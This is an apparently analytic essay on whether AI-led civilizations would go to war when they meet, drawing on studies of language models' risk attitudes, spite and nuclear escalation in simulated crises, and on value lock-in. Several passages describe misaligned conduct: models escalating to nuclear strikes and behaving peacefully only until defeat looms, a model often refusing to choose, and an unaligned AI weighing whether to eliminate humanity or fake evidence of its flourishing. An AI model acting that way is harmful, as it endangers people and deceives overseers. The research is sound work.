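An AI is human-aligned if it pursues goals that its human makers would endorse, and unaligned if it doesn't. An unaligned AI that cares only about making paperclips would want every galaxy its neighbour holds, even though it would hate nobody. A human-aligned civilization might want much less but still go to war over an insult.

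A civilization can be "conflict-prone" in several ways. It may want what others hold, be willing to risk a war, or be willing to threaten or harm others for its own satisfaction. It can have one of these traits without the others, as when a greedy civilization is too cautious to fight or a vengeful one has no interest in territory. Knowing that an AI is unaligned isn't enough to tell whether it has any of these traits.

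### Wanting more, and gambling to get it

The usual worry is that an unaligned AI would value the millionth galaxy as much as the first. Such an AI would be risk-neutral, meaning it values a gamble at its average result. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) considers a paperclip-making AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To keep it from trying, humans would have to offer it more than half of the universe. Most people would settle for far less, because each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Forethought thinks this is plausibly a large part of why humans rarely try to take over the world.

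The same reasoning applies when two frontiers meet. Suppose two equally strong civilizations dispute 1,000 galaxies and own nothing else. A war would ruin 100 galaxies, and the winner would take the other 900. The table compares three ways of valuing galaxies. The last column gives the highest chance of victory each side can expect for itself while some division still satisfies both.

| Value of *w* galaxies | Smallest share worth accepting at even odds | Highest chance of victory both can expect |
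|---|---|---|
| *w* (risk-neutral) | 450 | 56% |
| √*w* | 225 | 75% |
| 1 − e^(−0.01*w*) | 69 | 99% |

Risk-neutral civilizations can still make peace, but even modest overconfidence can lead them to fight. If each believes it has a 60% chance of winning, they fight, while the more cautious pairs can still agree. The last row uses the formula that Forethought recommends for AI systems, with galaxies in place of dollars. It describes an extremely cautious agent, which would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of owning the universe.

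Human-like caution might not help much in a border dispute, though. If a civilization in the second row already held a million safe galaxies elsewhere, it would want almost 450 of the disputed ones, about as many as the risk-neutral civilization, because winning or losing 1,000 galaxies would hardly change how much it valued each additional one. It would still be cautious about risking everything it had. Under the formula in the last row, the number of galaxies a civilization already holds makes no difference.

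Some human goals can also be fulfilled in proportion to resources. If you think twice as many happy lives are twice as good, an AI that shares your values will keep seeking more galaxies, just as a paperclip maximizer would.

An unaligned AI may also want very little. In *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences*, Mallen (2026) finds it quite plausible that an AI's unintended goals will take few resources to satisfy. For example, an AI that wants only a high score in its own records could get it with one computer. It might still expand to protect that computer, but contented civilizations of any kind are less likely to expand. The civilizations that meet will therefore tend to be ambitious or fearful, whether or not they are aligned with their makers.

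Caution also has disadvantages. If a neighbour knows that a cautious civilization will accept 69 galaxies, it may offer only 70. Forethought adds that an overly cautious AI might prefer a near-certain $10 from theft to a 51% chance of being paid $394. Such an AI might seize an undefended galaxy at a frontier rather than wait for a treaty that could fall through.

Current language models seem to be moving towards risk neutrality, the first row of the table. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a sure number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20 tokens. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.3 and GPT-5.6 at about 9.5, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Many of the newest models mostly calculated the average payoff and ignored details such as legal or moral constraints. But more capable models don't have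 to be risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and paid more attention to context, and Claude Opus 5.5 was so cautious that it often refused to choose.

Developers can also train AIs to be cautious. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that training a model to have a cautious character made it risk-averse even in settings unlike those it was trained on. The models had only 9 to 31 billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently. But an AI's attitude to risk seems to depend partly on training choices that have little to do with whether it shares human goals.

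These tests are very different from decisions about war. Mikaelson and colleagues used only lotteries with even odds, and they warn that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict how it acts when it has real tasks and power.

### Concern for victims

A human-aligned civilization would presumably care about the people it killed. Suppose it is risk-neutral about galaxies and expects a war to leave it with 450 on average, but considers the deaths as bad as losing another 100. War would then be worth 350 galaxies to it, so it would accept a smaller share to keep the peace than if it ignored the deaths. An AI that doesn't care about its victims has one less reason to avoid war.

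But concern for others can also cause wars. A compassionate civilization might attack a neighbour to stop it from creating suffering, while an AI that only wanted to make paperclips wouldn't care how its neighbour treated anyone. Many people also hold some things sacred, such as a holy place, and wouldn't trade them for anything. An AI that shared those values might refuse a compromise that an AI without them would accept.

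A civilization that cares about others can also be extorted through that concern, since a neighbour can threaten to create suffering in the territory it already controls. To extort an AI that only wants to make paperclips, the neighbour would have to threaten that AI's factories, which are much harder to reach.

Some unaligned AIs would be easier to threaten. An AI that wanted no staples to exist anywhere would be as vulnerable to extortion as a civilization that wanted no suffering anywhere. But if an extortionist carried out its threat to fill a galaxy with staples, the staples themselves would hurt nobody else.

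### Spite and revenge

*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) defines spite as wanting to frustrate others' preferences for its own sake, at least under some conditions. This includes general malice, hatred of a particular group, and vengefulness. An AI that punishes cheats only to deter them isn't spiteful.

Spite makes peace harder because a spiteful civilization dislikes what its neighbour keeps in a settlement. Suppose two risk-neutral civilizations dispute the same 1,000 galaxies at even odds, and each galaxy the neighbour ends up with bothers a civilization *s* times as much as a galaxy of its own pleases it. The smallest share it will accept is

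(450 + 550*s*) / (1 + *s*).

The smallest share a civilization will accept is 450 galaxies without spite, 483 if *s* is 0.5 and 500 if *s* is 1. If *s* is 1 on both sides, they will accept only an even split, and if it is any higher on both sides, no split will satisfy them. If only one side is spiteful, a deal is still possible because the other will accept as few as 450 galaxies. The calculation covers only spite about how many galaxies the neighbour has, not a wish to see the neighbour destroyed.

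Macé and colleagues describe four ways that training could make an AI spiteful:

- An AI known to take revenge may get better offers, because others are afraid to provoke it. Training that rewards good bargains could then favour vengefulness.
- If developers keep whichever of several competing AIs scores highest, an AI can improve its chances by harming the others.
- People often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, and an AI that learns from people may copy them.
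- An AI may learn to punish cheats and then do it far too harshly. If everyone in training cooperates for fear of endless punishment, nobody ever has to carry it out, so training never corrects its severity.

An unaligned AI could become spiteful in any of these ways. A human-aligned one is especially likely to copy people, since its makers want it to learn what they value. Macé and colleagues cite a review which found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when they take revenge, and sometimes take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment, and hatred of outsiders has played a large part in genocides. People also tend to negotiate as though one side's gain must be the other's loss, even when both could gain.

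Whether a human-aligned AI would keep these vices depends on whose goals it pursues, and on whether it follows people's impulses or what they would want after careful thought. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* points out that a future in which some humans control the most powerful AI isn't obviously a great one. Losing control wouldn't remove the danger either, since an AI that learned from human writing could pick up our vengefulness without our sympathy.

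Making an aligned AI less spiteful could lead rivals to offer it worse deals. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is or may have already fixed their own policies. Both possibilities seem even more likely when the rival is an alien civilization.

Some current models make choices that look spiteful. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) asked eight models to choose how many points they and another model would get. In one version, a model could take 5 points and give its peer 7, or take 4 and give its peer 1. It could also lose a point to make its peer lose 6. Under the assumptions of the formula above, a model would take 4 points instead of 5 only if *s* were more than one sixth. Some models gave up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others took as many as they could. The researchers described the task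 as an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so some models may have been trying to win a contest rather than to hurt anyone.

In another test, a participant with 10 points watches someone divide 30 points with a third person. The participant can give up as many as 9 points to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. According to *Outraged AI* (2025), language models give more weight to emotion than to the points they lose when they enforce fairness. Such behaviour could discourage cheating among agents who agree on what is fair. But two civilizations with different ideas of fairness might punish each other repeatedly, each believing that the other had started it.

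### Language models in simulated wars

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries and found that several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than human national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

Payne (2026) ran a longer and more detailed simulation in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.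 Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the other side couldn't tell that this was an accident.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. When one side threatened or carried out a nuclear strike, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases accidents escalated a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2.

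The models behaved very differently when games had a deadline. GPT-5.2 was restrained without one and lost all four games, but with one it escalated much further and won six of eight. Claude won all six games without a deadline and only two of six with one. Two expanding civilizations also face a deadline as the gap between their frontiers closes, so an AI that seems peaceful during millions of years of observation might act differently as contact nears.

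Being copies of the same system didn't guarantee peace. Two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn, and their game had ended by the seventh. In a different scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

These games are weak evidence about how a distant civilization would behave. Payne's prompts told the models what kind of leader to play, and one of the leaders was unpredictable and tolerant of risk. Gemini's erratic play may therefore reflect its role as much as any lasting tendency. Some scenarios also described an opportunity that might not come again. Every game had a winner and a loser, which gave the models little reason to compromise. They also had nothing real to lose, and may have been imitating the Cold War strategists in their training data.

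The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios. Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, might also behave differently. An AI that leads a civilization across galaxies would have its own goals instead of an assigned role, and it might have revised itself many times since it was trained on Earth.

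Payne also did not compare aligned models with unaligned ones, but his results suggest that a model can seem gentle in some situations and become dangerous under pressure. He suspects that training on human ratings taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this restraint. If he is right, developers who had never seen their AI face defeat could wrongly believe it was peaceful.

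### When the other side is unaligned too

The civilization that Earth's descendants meet may be run by its own unaligned AI, which would find a human-aligned civilization's goals unfamiliar. Goldstein suggests reducing the risk of war between humans and AI by designing AI systems that analyse information as humans do, and by giving them more in common with us, such as territory of their own. This could help humans and AI understand each other, but it wouldn't make the AI any more similar to aliens.

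Two unaligned AIs might find each other easier to deal with. If each wants only a lot of something simple, they can divide the galaxies by number without arguing about how anyone should live. If one has complicated human values and the other has a simple goal, they may want different things and so have more to trade, but the one with human values would also be easier to extort.

Perhaps any AI that can travel between galaxies would avoid wasting them in a war. A very capable AI should at least avoid simple mistakes, such as thinking that one side's gain must be the other's loss. It might also estimate its chances of winning more accurately and find better ways to check that a neighbour is keeping a promise.

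However, two sides that make no mistakes may still go to war because they keep secrets from each other or can't rely on each other's promises. Greater intelligence doesn't remove spite either, because spite is a preference rather than a reasoning error. An AI that values revenge will get better at taking it as it becomes more capable.

### If the AI expects company

An AI that expects to meet other civilizations may have a reason to behave well long before it meets them. A neighbour might judge it by how it treated weaker beings, including the humans who made it. The neighbour might also have an AI that is loyal to its makers and would punish another AI for killing its own.

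Sparing humanity would take very little of an unaligned AI's resources, so even a tiny reduction in the risk of war could justify it. Suppose the AI expects to settle a million galaxies, sees a 50% chance of meeting an equal, and would lose 100,000 galaxies in a war. If sparing humanity lowered the chance of war at such a meeting by one in a billion, it would save the AI an average of 0.00005 galaxies. That is 5 million stars, assuming a hundred billion per galaxy, and humanity could live around one. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would have the most to gain from this precaution.

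But an effect this small could easily go the other way. A reputation for ruthlessness might deter attackers. Humans might also build a second AI to challenge the first, or help the newcomers when they arrived. If these considerations outweighed the value of a good reputation, the same calculation would favour getting rid of humanity.

Sparing humanity requires so little that even a hostile AI could do it, and a neighbour might learn nothing from it. Generous treatment would be more convincing, but a civilization hundreds of millions of light years away would find it very hard to check whether humans were flourishing. The AI could keep them in misery, or kill them and send false evidence. The neighbour also might not care about humans.

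Some AIs might have a reason to behave well even if nobody could find out, because they might regard their own choices as evidence of what similar AIs choose elsewhere. If such an AI spares weaker beings, other AIs that think like it probably do the same, including any that are stronger than it. But it might instead conclude that ruthless AIs are the ones that survive, and take its own ruthlessness as a sign that it will survive too.

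A human-aligned AI would look after humans anyway. If a neighbour could tell aligned and unaligned AIs apart, it would therefore learn more from an unaligned AI having spared humanity, because that AI would have shown restraint towards beings it didn't care about.

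## How much would a conflict destroy, and compared with what?

When two expanding civilizations meet, a conflict can cause several kinds of loss:

- Both sides may use up resources on fighting, or on arming for a war that never comes.
- A war may destroy regions that one side has settled.
- One side may lose territory to a neighbour that uses it for other ends.
- One side may create suffering to carry out a threat.

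A war may waste fewer resources than the scale of the destruction suggests. An attacker that vaporizes every habitat in a galaxy leaves nearly all the matter in place. If survivors or newcomers take 5 million years to rebuild, and the galaxy would have been useful for 10 billion, they lose only 0.05% of that time. The deaths would then be the main loss. Wiblin expects war to waste little of the universe's resources in the long run, because mature civilizations are hard to dislodge. Arming could waste more, since a civilization may feel it has to stay armed as long as it has neighbours.

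Territory can change hands without any destruction. The civilization that loses it would count everything it would have done there as a loss. An impartial observer would count only the difference between what the two civilizations would do with the territory, and might prefer the new owner.

A galaxy full of suffering is worse than an empty one, which has no value. How much worse is a moral question, and the answer can determine which loss matters most.

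### An expected-loss calculation

Suppose a civilization with a million galaxies meets a neighbour. All the numbers here are invented. The civilization produces one unit of value from each galaxy, and the neighbour produces 0.6 units from each galaxy it takes. A galaxy that a threatener fills with suffering contains as much suffering as a well-used one contains happiness.

| Loss | Chance | Galaxies affected | Expected loss if suffering counts as much as happiness | Expected loss if suffering counts 1,000 times as much |
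|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resources spent on arming | 100% | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Galaxies ruined permanently | 10% | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Galaxies lost to the neighbour | 10% | 50,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Galaxies filled with suffering | 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 100,000 |

Carried-out threats make up less than 1% of the total expected loss if suffering and happiness count equally, half if suffering counts 140 times as much, and 88% if it counts 1,000 times as much. The result also depends heavily on the chance that someone carries out such a threat, which nobody has estimated. If that chance were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100, suffering would have to count 14,000 times as much as happiness for these threats to make up half of the loss.

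*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) calls a moral view "disvalue-focused" if it holds that preventing bad things matters much more than creating good ones. Some people go further and believe no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering. On that view, only the last row of the table matters, provided neither civilization causes extreme suffering in other ways.

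Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could still worry most about threats. A threatener would design its galaxies to be as bad as possible, while a civilization with many aims would probably not devote its galaxies entirely to happiness. So a threatener's galaxy might contain far more suffering than an ordinary one contains happiness.

### If Earth's civilization never expands

The table compares a conflict with a peaceful meeting. To judge whether Earth's expansion is good overall, we need to compare it with a future in which Earth never expands and other civilizations may settle some of the same space. Wiblin says the value of our taking over the galaxy depends on whether we are better than the "replacement civilisation" that might come along later. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that once civilizations meet, what matters is whether we influence the mix and whether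 our influence makes it better.

Suppose Earth's civilization would settle *N* galaxies and produce value *u* from each. Without it, others would settle a share *s* of those galaxies and produce value *a* from each. Our expansion then adds

*N*(*u* − *sa*).

The table shows the result if *N* is a million, *u* is 1 and others would settle 84% of the galaxies. It leaves out any effect on the rest of the universe.

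| Value that others produce per galaxy | Value that our expansion adds |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | −260,000 |
| 1 | 160,000 |
| 0.5 | 580,000 |
| 0 | 1,000,000 |
| −0.5 | 1,420,000 |

If other civilizations would use the space much better than we would, our expansion does harm even if everyone in our galaxies is happy. If they would fill it with suffering, our settling it does more good than it would in an empty universe.

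William MacAskill, quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, thinks one could reasonably put a 90% chance on another technological species evolving if humans die out, and a 90% chance on aliens settling the places we would have settled. If the two are independent, the chance that neither happens is 1%. Preventing human extinction would then mostly change how someone uses the resources in those places, rather than whether anyone does.

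### How much would others recover?

Maxime Riché develops this comparison in a series of posts that began in 2025. He proposes that other civilizations would claim most of the resources humanity could have claimed, and that they would produce about as much value from them as humanity would. If both are true, whether humanity expands matters much less than how well it would use the resources it claimed.

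In *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources*, Riché's best guess is that if we didn't exist, other civilizations would settle at least 84% of what we would have settled. His conservative estimate is 64%, based on Finnveden's model, in which the other 36% would be lost. He got the 84% figure by measuring areas on a graph of Cook's simulation results, so it is less precise than it looks.

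Both estimates rely on *evidential decision theory*, in which the right choice is the act that would be the best news, including news about what any exact copies of you elsewhere choose. Using *causal decision theory*, in which only the effects of your own act matter, Riché finds that the share others would recover is at most 50% with Cook's results and 1% with Finnveden's.

An invented example shows why the theories disagree so much. Suppose an empty universe and a crowded one seem equally likely. In the empty universe, we are alone and would settle a million galaxies. In the crowded universe, we would settle 50,000 galaxies, but others would settle 90% of them if we didn't, and 1,000 copies of us elsewhere face the same choice.

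If you count only your own galaxies, the empty universe gets 20 times as much weight as the crowded one because you can settle more there. On average, others would recover about 4% of what you would have settled. If you count all the copies' galaxies, the crowded universe has 50 million galaxies at stake, and the average share recovered rises to 88%.

Riché argues that even someone unsure which decision theory is right should act mostly on the evidential one, because much more is at stake if there are many copies. He admits that this reasoning isn't fully rigorous. A believer in causal decision theory has no obvious reason to let the size of the stakes decide which theory to follow. Riché also notes that exact copies shouldn't exist if the universe is finite and some of its starting conditions could vary continuously.

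Earth might also produce another technological species in the one to two billion years that Riché thinks it has left, which would raise the share recovered under either theory. But other civilizations might arrive as much as 40 billion years later than we would, and stars would burn out in the meantime. Riché speculates that this delay would waste about 6% of the resources on average, which lowers his best estimate from 84% to 79%.

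Even if he is right about the 84% and others would use the space as well as we would, our expansion would have about a sixth of the value it would have if nobody else could settle that space. A sixth of a million galaxies is still about 170,000 galaxies.

### Is humanity typical?

Riché starts from the principle of mediocrity, under which we treat humanity as a typical expanding civilization unless we have evidence that it is unusual. In *The Convergent Path to the Stars*, he argues that the civilizations that take the most space may be less varied than people assume, because they have won a long series of races.

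Life made from carbon and water probably produces civilizations sooner than other kinds of life, so it would take more of the universe. A planet must be large enough to keep its atmosphere and moving tectonic plates, but small enough for large animals to cope with its gravity. The winning species is probably a social land animal that has a large brain and learns well from others. Competition between regions, countries and companies then decides who shapes the AI that leads the expansion. Riché suggests that between 10 and 10,000 people might shape it on Earth.

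Riché says the post leaves out the arguments against similarity. One is that these races select mainly for the ability to expand, which is weak evidence of what a civilization does with its galaxies. A species might need cooperation to build spacecraft, yet care only about its own members. Another is that much of the evidence on the later races comes from Earth's history, a single case.

Even if we can't predict what any particular civilization would do, we could still expect ours to do more good than an alien one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on reflection we would approve of the values of 10% of alien civilizations and 30% of the civilizations that humans might create. We could then expect ours to do three times as much good. Riché accepts that his similarity claim fails if only our precise values matter, alien values vary much more than human ones, and we succeed in giving our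 values to AI.

People can also try to make humanity better than typical. In the earlier example, our expansion adds 160,000 units if we and others both produce 1 unit per galaxy. If we raised our output to 1.3 units per galaxy, our expansion would add 460,000. Riché's argument gives good reason to improve how we would use space, but if we succeed, humanity will no longer be typical and its expansion will be more valuable.

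Mediocrity is therefore a reasonable starting guess for someone who has no idea whose values are better, but it is weak evidence that those values are equally good.

### The dispute over human and alien values

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think settlement by others may well be worse than settlement by our descendants. They argue that what we would want on reflection probably depends partly on human culture or the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than other settlers to want it too. This argument is strongest if there is no moral truth that every intelligent species would discover.

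They also expect that future agents will rarely value exactly what we consider bad. If the same is true of aliens, a civilization with unfamiliar goals would do less good than ours but also less harm. DiGiovanni (2021), quoted in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, doubts that unfamiliar goals would reduce the harm by much, because bad outcomes may be simpler to produce than good ones.

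DiGiovanni thinks that arguments about whether humans are better than aliens are unlikely to be robust, because we know of only one species that might settle space. Humans have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other people and, in part, to animals. But they have committed genocide, rapidly expanded factory farming, and shown more planned aggression than other primates. Impartial concern for others might depend on an accident of culture, or it might arise wherever economies develop in a certain way. Because of this uncertainty, DiGiovanni prefers improving the quality of future lives to changing the chance of extinction in either direction.

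The same post quotes passages from 2015 in which Brian Tomasik finds it plausible that humans are more compassionate than a random alien species would be. His reason is partly a selection effect, since humans value compassion highly and a random species probably values something else more. If bonobos had taken our place on Earth, they might have been kinder than humans, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have been much less kind.

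Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that any species able to settle space would need to cooperate rather than fight endlessly, and so might be more peaceful than humans. Tomasik replied that a species could instead keep the peace through authoritarian rule, or through strong loyalty to its own group but not to outsiders. Either kind of species might still be dangerous to other civilizations.

Tomasik also sees a danger in human settlement. Our descendants may create minds like ours that could suffer in ways we would recognize, whereas alien computers might contain less of what we count as suffering. He adds that competition among more agents for the same space might itself be dangerous. So someone who thought humans were kinder than aliens might still prefer one alien civilization to two rivals.

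### What an unaligned takeover would take

The presence of other civilizations changes how bad it would be for an unaligned AI to take over Earth and expand. Suppose civilizations from Earth and elsewhere could reach 20 million galaxies in total. If neighbours exist, Earth's civilization settles one million of these galaxies. Without Earth's civilization, the neighbours would settle 84% of that million, and they create as much value from each galaxy as humans would. The unaligned AI produces nothing of value. The table gives the total value in millions of units.

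| What happens on Earth | No neighbours | Good neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A human-aligned civilization expands | 20 | 20 |
| Nobody expands | 0 | 19.84 |
| An unaligned AI expands | 0 | 19, before any harm from conflict |

In an empty universe, the takeover and extinction each lose all 20 million units. With good neighbours, the takeover loses only one million, because the neighbours hold everything else. But in that case it is 840,000 units worse than extinction, because the AI occupies galaxies that the neighbours would have used well.

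The AI may also harm its neighbours at the border. Suppose a war would ruin 500,000 of their galaxies, and having the AI next door makes that war 10 percentage points more likely. This adds 50,000 units to the expected loss. The AI might also threaten to create suffering. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* suggests that conflicts involving a lot of suffering are less likely if aliens care about suffering more than our AI does. Such aliens would be less willing to cause suffering, but also easier to extort.

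Extinction and AI takeover are very different disasters if good neighbours exist. Maxwell Tabarrok (2022), in *Parfit Singer Aliens*, argues that discovering morally valuable aliens would shrink the gap between extinction and lesser catastrophes. People who care about the far future should then be more willing to accept risky technologies, such as AI and biotechnology, that could bring either extinction or a wonderful future. This reasoning applies to a disaster that leaves space free for others, but not to AI if the bad outcome is a hostile civilization that expands.

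The comparison reverses if the neighbours are worse than the AI. If they would produce −0.5 units per galaxy, an AI that fills its million galaxies with paperclips prevents a loss of 420,000 units, because the neighbours would otherwise have taken 840,000 of those galaxies.

Evolved aliens might have more in common with us than an unaligned AI does, since raising young and living in groups could have led them to care somewhat about others. Developers select AI systems mostly for usefulness, and one with an unintended goal could pursue something we find worthless. But today's AI systems learn from human writing, so even an unaligned one could have values closer to ours than any alien's. Shared concerns can also make a civilization more dangerous, since a species that understands suffering might want to cause it.

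### Why peace is worth something to the undecided

Someone who has no idea which of two civilizations has better values can still prefer that they don't fight. Suppose civilizations A and B dispute 1,000 galaxies. One would produce 1 unit of value from each galaxy and the other 0.5, and each is equally likely to be the better one. The expected value of a galaxy is then 0.75 units, whoever holds it. Any peaceful division has an expected value of 750 units, while a war that ruins 100 galaxies reduces this to 675, whoever wins.

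Peace can also be better for someone who favours one side. Suppose A is 80% likely to be the better civilization, which makes its galaxies worth 0.9 units on average and B's 0.6. A certain victory for A would be worth 810 units, compared with 750 for an even split. But if A were certain to win, it could probably get nearly everything in a settlement, which would be worth up to 900. A settlement that gives each side a share equal to its chance of winning produces the same average shares as war without ruining any galaxies.

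This argument depends on the disputed galaxies being better, on average, in use than empty. Someone who expected both civilizations to cause great suffering might not regret a war that left the galaxies empty. They would still have reason to oppose threats to create more suffering, and any war likely to lead to such threats.

Peace also gives both civilizations time to learn that they were wrong about what matters. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call the value of leaving a decision to wiser successors "option value". They think avoiding human extinction has little option value, because indifferent or malicious agents would probably control the worst futures and make worse decisions than we would. A truce with such a neighbour might prevent a war without improving what the neighbour does with its galaxies.

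## Would dispositions given to AI systems now last until a meeting?

Earth's descendants may not meet another civilization for hundreds of millions of years. The AI systems that negotiate for them will be the product of many upgrades and will know far more about bargaining than anyone does today, so they seem unlikely to need our help. The optimistic view is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) mentions Allan Dafoe's name for this view, the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well as a human.) Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) discusses a broader objection, that the effects of anything we do now will "wash out" over such long periods.

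The usual reply is that later systems will improve their skills but may not want to change their goals. Suppose an AI must choose between two designs for its successor. One would accept a settlement of 450 galaxies, and the other would fight for a 50% chance of 1,000 and otherwise get none. A risk-neutral AI would build the one that fights, because fighting yields 500 galaxies on average. An AI that values *w* galaxies at √*w* would build the one that settles, because √450 is about 21 and half of √1,000 is about 16. Each AI picks the successor that shares its attitude to risk, and greater intelligence wouldn't change either choice.

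The same is true of spite, but only if the AI values revenge for its own sake. If it takes revenge only because it believes that revenge deters attackers, a better-informed successor will stop once revenge no longer deters them.

### Goals passed from one system to the next

A digital system can copy its goals almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has a 1% chance of damage. A system that keeps nine copies and uses the majority value will misread the bit about once in 80 million reads, provided the errors are independent. Keeping the copies in different places protects them from local disasters.

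Learning is a greater danger to an AI's dispositions than copying errors. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, points out that humans seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking. If AI systems do the same, new experiences could occasionally change their values. A goal can also change when the concepts that define it change. For example, an AI told to protect "people" may have to decide whether software minds count as people.

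The report suggests several defences. A civilization could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, or run an unchanged copy of the original system to judge difficult cases. It could also give several copies the same facts in different orders and check whether they agree. If some line of thought kept changing the systems' values, a sufficiently cautious civilization could forbid it, even if that ended progress in philosophy. A civilization that allowed open-ended reflection might find that all thoughtful AI systems end up with similar values, in which case their initial values would matter little.

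The chance that a trait survives depends on how often one system hands over to another. The table assumes that each handover has the same independent chance of losing the trait.

| Chance of losing the trait at each handover | Survives 2 handovers | Survives 10 | Survives 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 0.1% | Almost never |
| 10% | 81% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 1% | 98% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

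Probes that follow Armstrong and Sandberg's plan need only about two rounds of copying. A frontier that advances 200 million light years in hops of 2 million light years needs 100 rounds, but careful copying could keep the loss at each hop far below 0.1%.

The riskiest handovers are probably the next few on Earth, because developers train new models, often with different data and methods, instead of copying old ones. If ten more generations separate today's models from the first AI that can choose its own successor, and each has a 50% chance of losing a given trait, the trait has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. Developers could improve those odds by deliberately training the trait into every generation, but its survival would then depend on the training method staying in use.

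### Institutions run by AI

An institution could also preserve a policy. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes how a world government might do this by training an AGI to understand and enforce a constitution, giving it control of the police and the military, and storing copies of it in many places. If anyone doubted that the AGI's successors were still loyal, the government could restart the original and ask it. Two countries could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

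Such a constitution might regulate how AI systems bargain, for example by forbidding them to create suffering to carry out a threat. Expeditions to distant galaxies could carry identical copies of it, along with agreed procedures for settling any differences that develop.

The lock-in report presents its claims about storing values and defending an institution as solid. It expresses less confidence that AI systems can be aligned with a chosen goal and kept that way, because nobody can list every possible source of drift. It also assumes that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic power. Otherwise a rival could overthrow it, although a strong advantage for defenders might let several such institutions coexist. The report considers alien civilizations the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable arrangement, but for our purposes the arrangement only needs to last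 until the aliens arrive.

History gives little reason to expect dispositions to last that long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Digital rulers wouldn't age, but this may not help much, since Sandberg's analysis indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Past regimes also depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides, and AI systems that can't rebel would remove that source of instability.

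Even if lock-in is feasible, it may not be likely, because people may not want to build an institution that they can't later change. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, names lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case that this century could shape the very long-run future, and calls his discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The lock-in report has since given a much more detailed argument, but mostly about what is possible.

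### Commitments made too early

An AI could bind its successors on purpose. During a dispute on Earth, for example, it might design them never to accept less than half of anything they contest. Commitment races give AI systems a reason to do this before they know much about whom they will face. If the rule has no end date, it will still apply when those successors meet a stronger civilization that never accepts less than 60%.

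AI systems have little reason to make such a commitment specifically against aliens, who couldn't see it for a very long time. The greater danger is that a general rule is adopted for some local purpose and nobody thinks to limit it.

A commitment fails if later systems control the hardware and want to remove the commitment. Its makers can also include a way out. Clifton suggests one in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, a hierarchy in which two sides whose commitments clash bargain again, and then once more if that fails. This could prevent a war between one civilization committed to demanding 50% and another committed to demanding 60%, but only if both had included something like it.

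### Probes already on their way

The Sun puts out enough energy in six hours to launch a probe at every reachable galaxy, so a single decision might determine how AI systems behave across a civilization. A radio signal travels faster than any probe, so a later correction could still reach the probes, although people often describe them as impossible to recall. If the probes move at a fraction *v* of light speed, a correction sent *T* years after launch catches up with them *T*/(1 − *v*) years after launch.

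The table ignores cosmic expansion. Its last column assumes that another civilization starts a billion light years away at the same moment and expands at the same speed.

| Speed of probes (fraction of light speed) | When a correction sent after 1,000 years arrives | Last chance to send one that arrives before the frontiers meet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,000 years after launch | 500 million years after launch |
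| 0.9 | 10,000 years | 56 million years |
| 0.99 | 100,000 years | 5 million years |

The home civilization would therefore have millions of years to notice a mistake, even with very fast probes, but it would be difficult to get the probes to accept a correction. A probe that accepts new instructions by radio might also accept them from an enemy, so its designers have a reason to make it refuse all such instructions. They could instead make it require proof that a message comes from home, but whoever controlled home in the future could then change the probes' goals for the worse.

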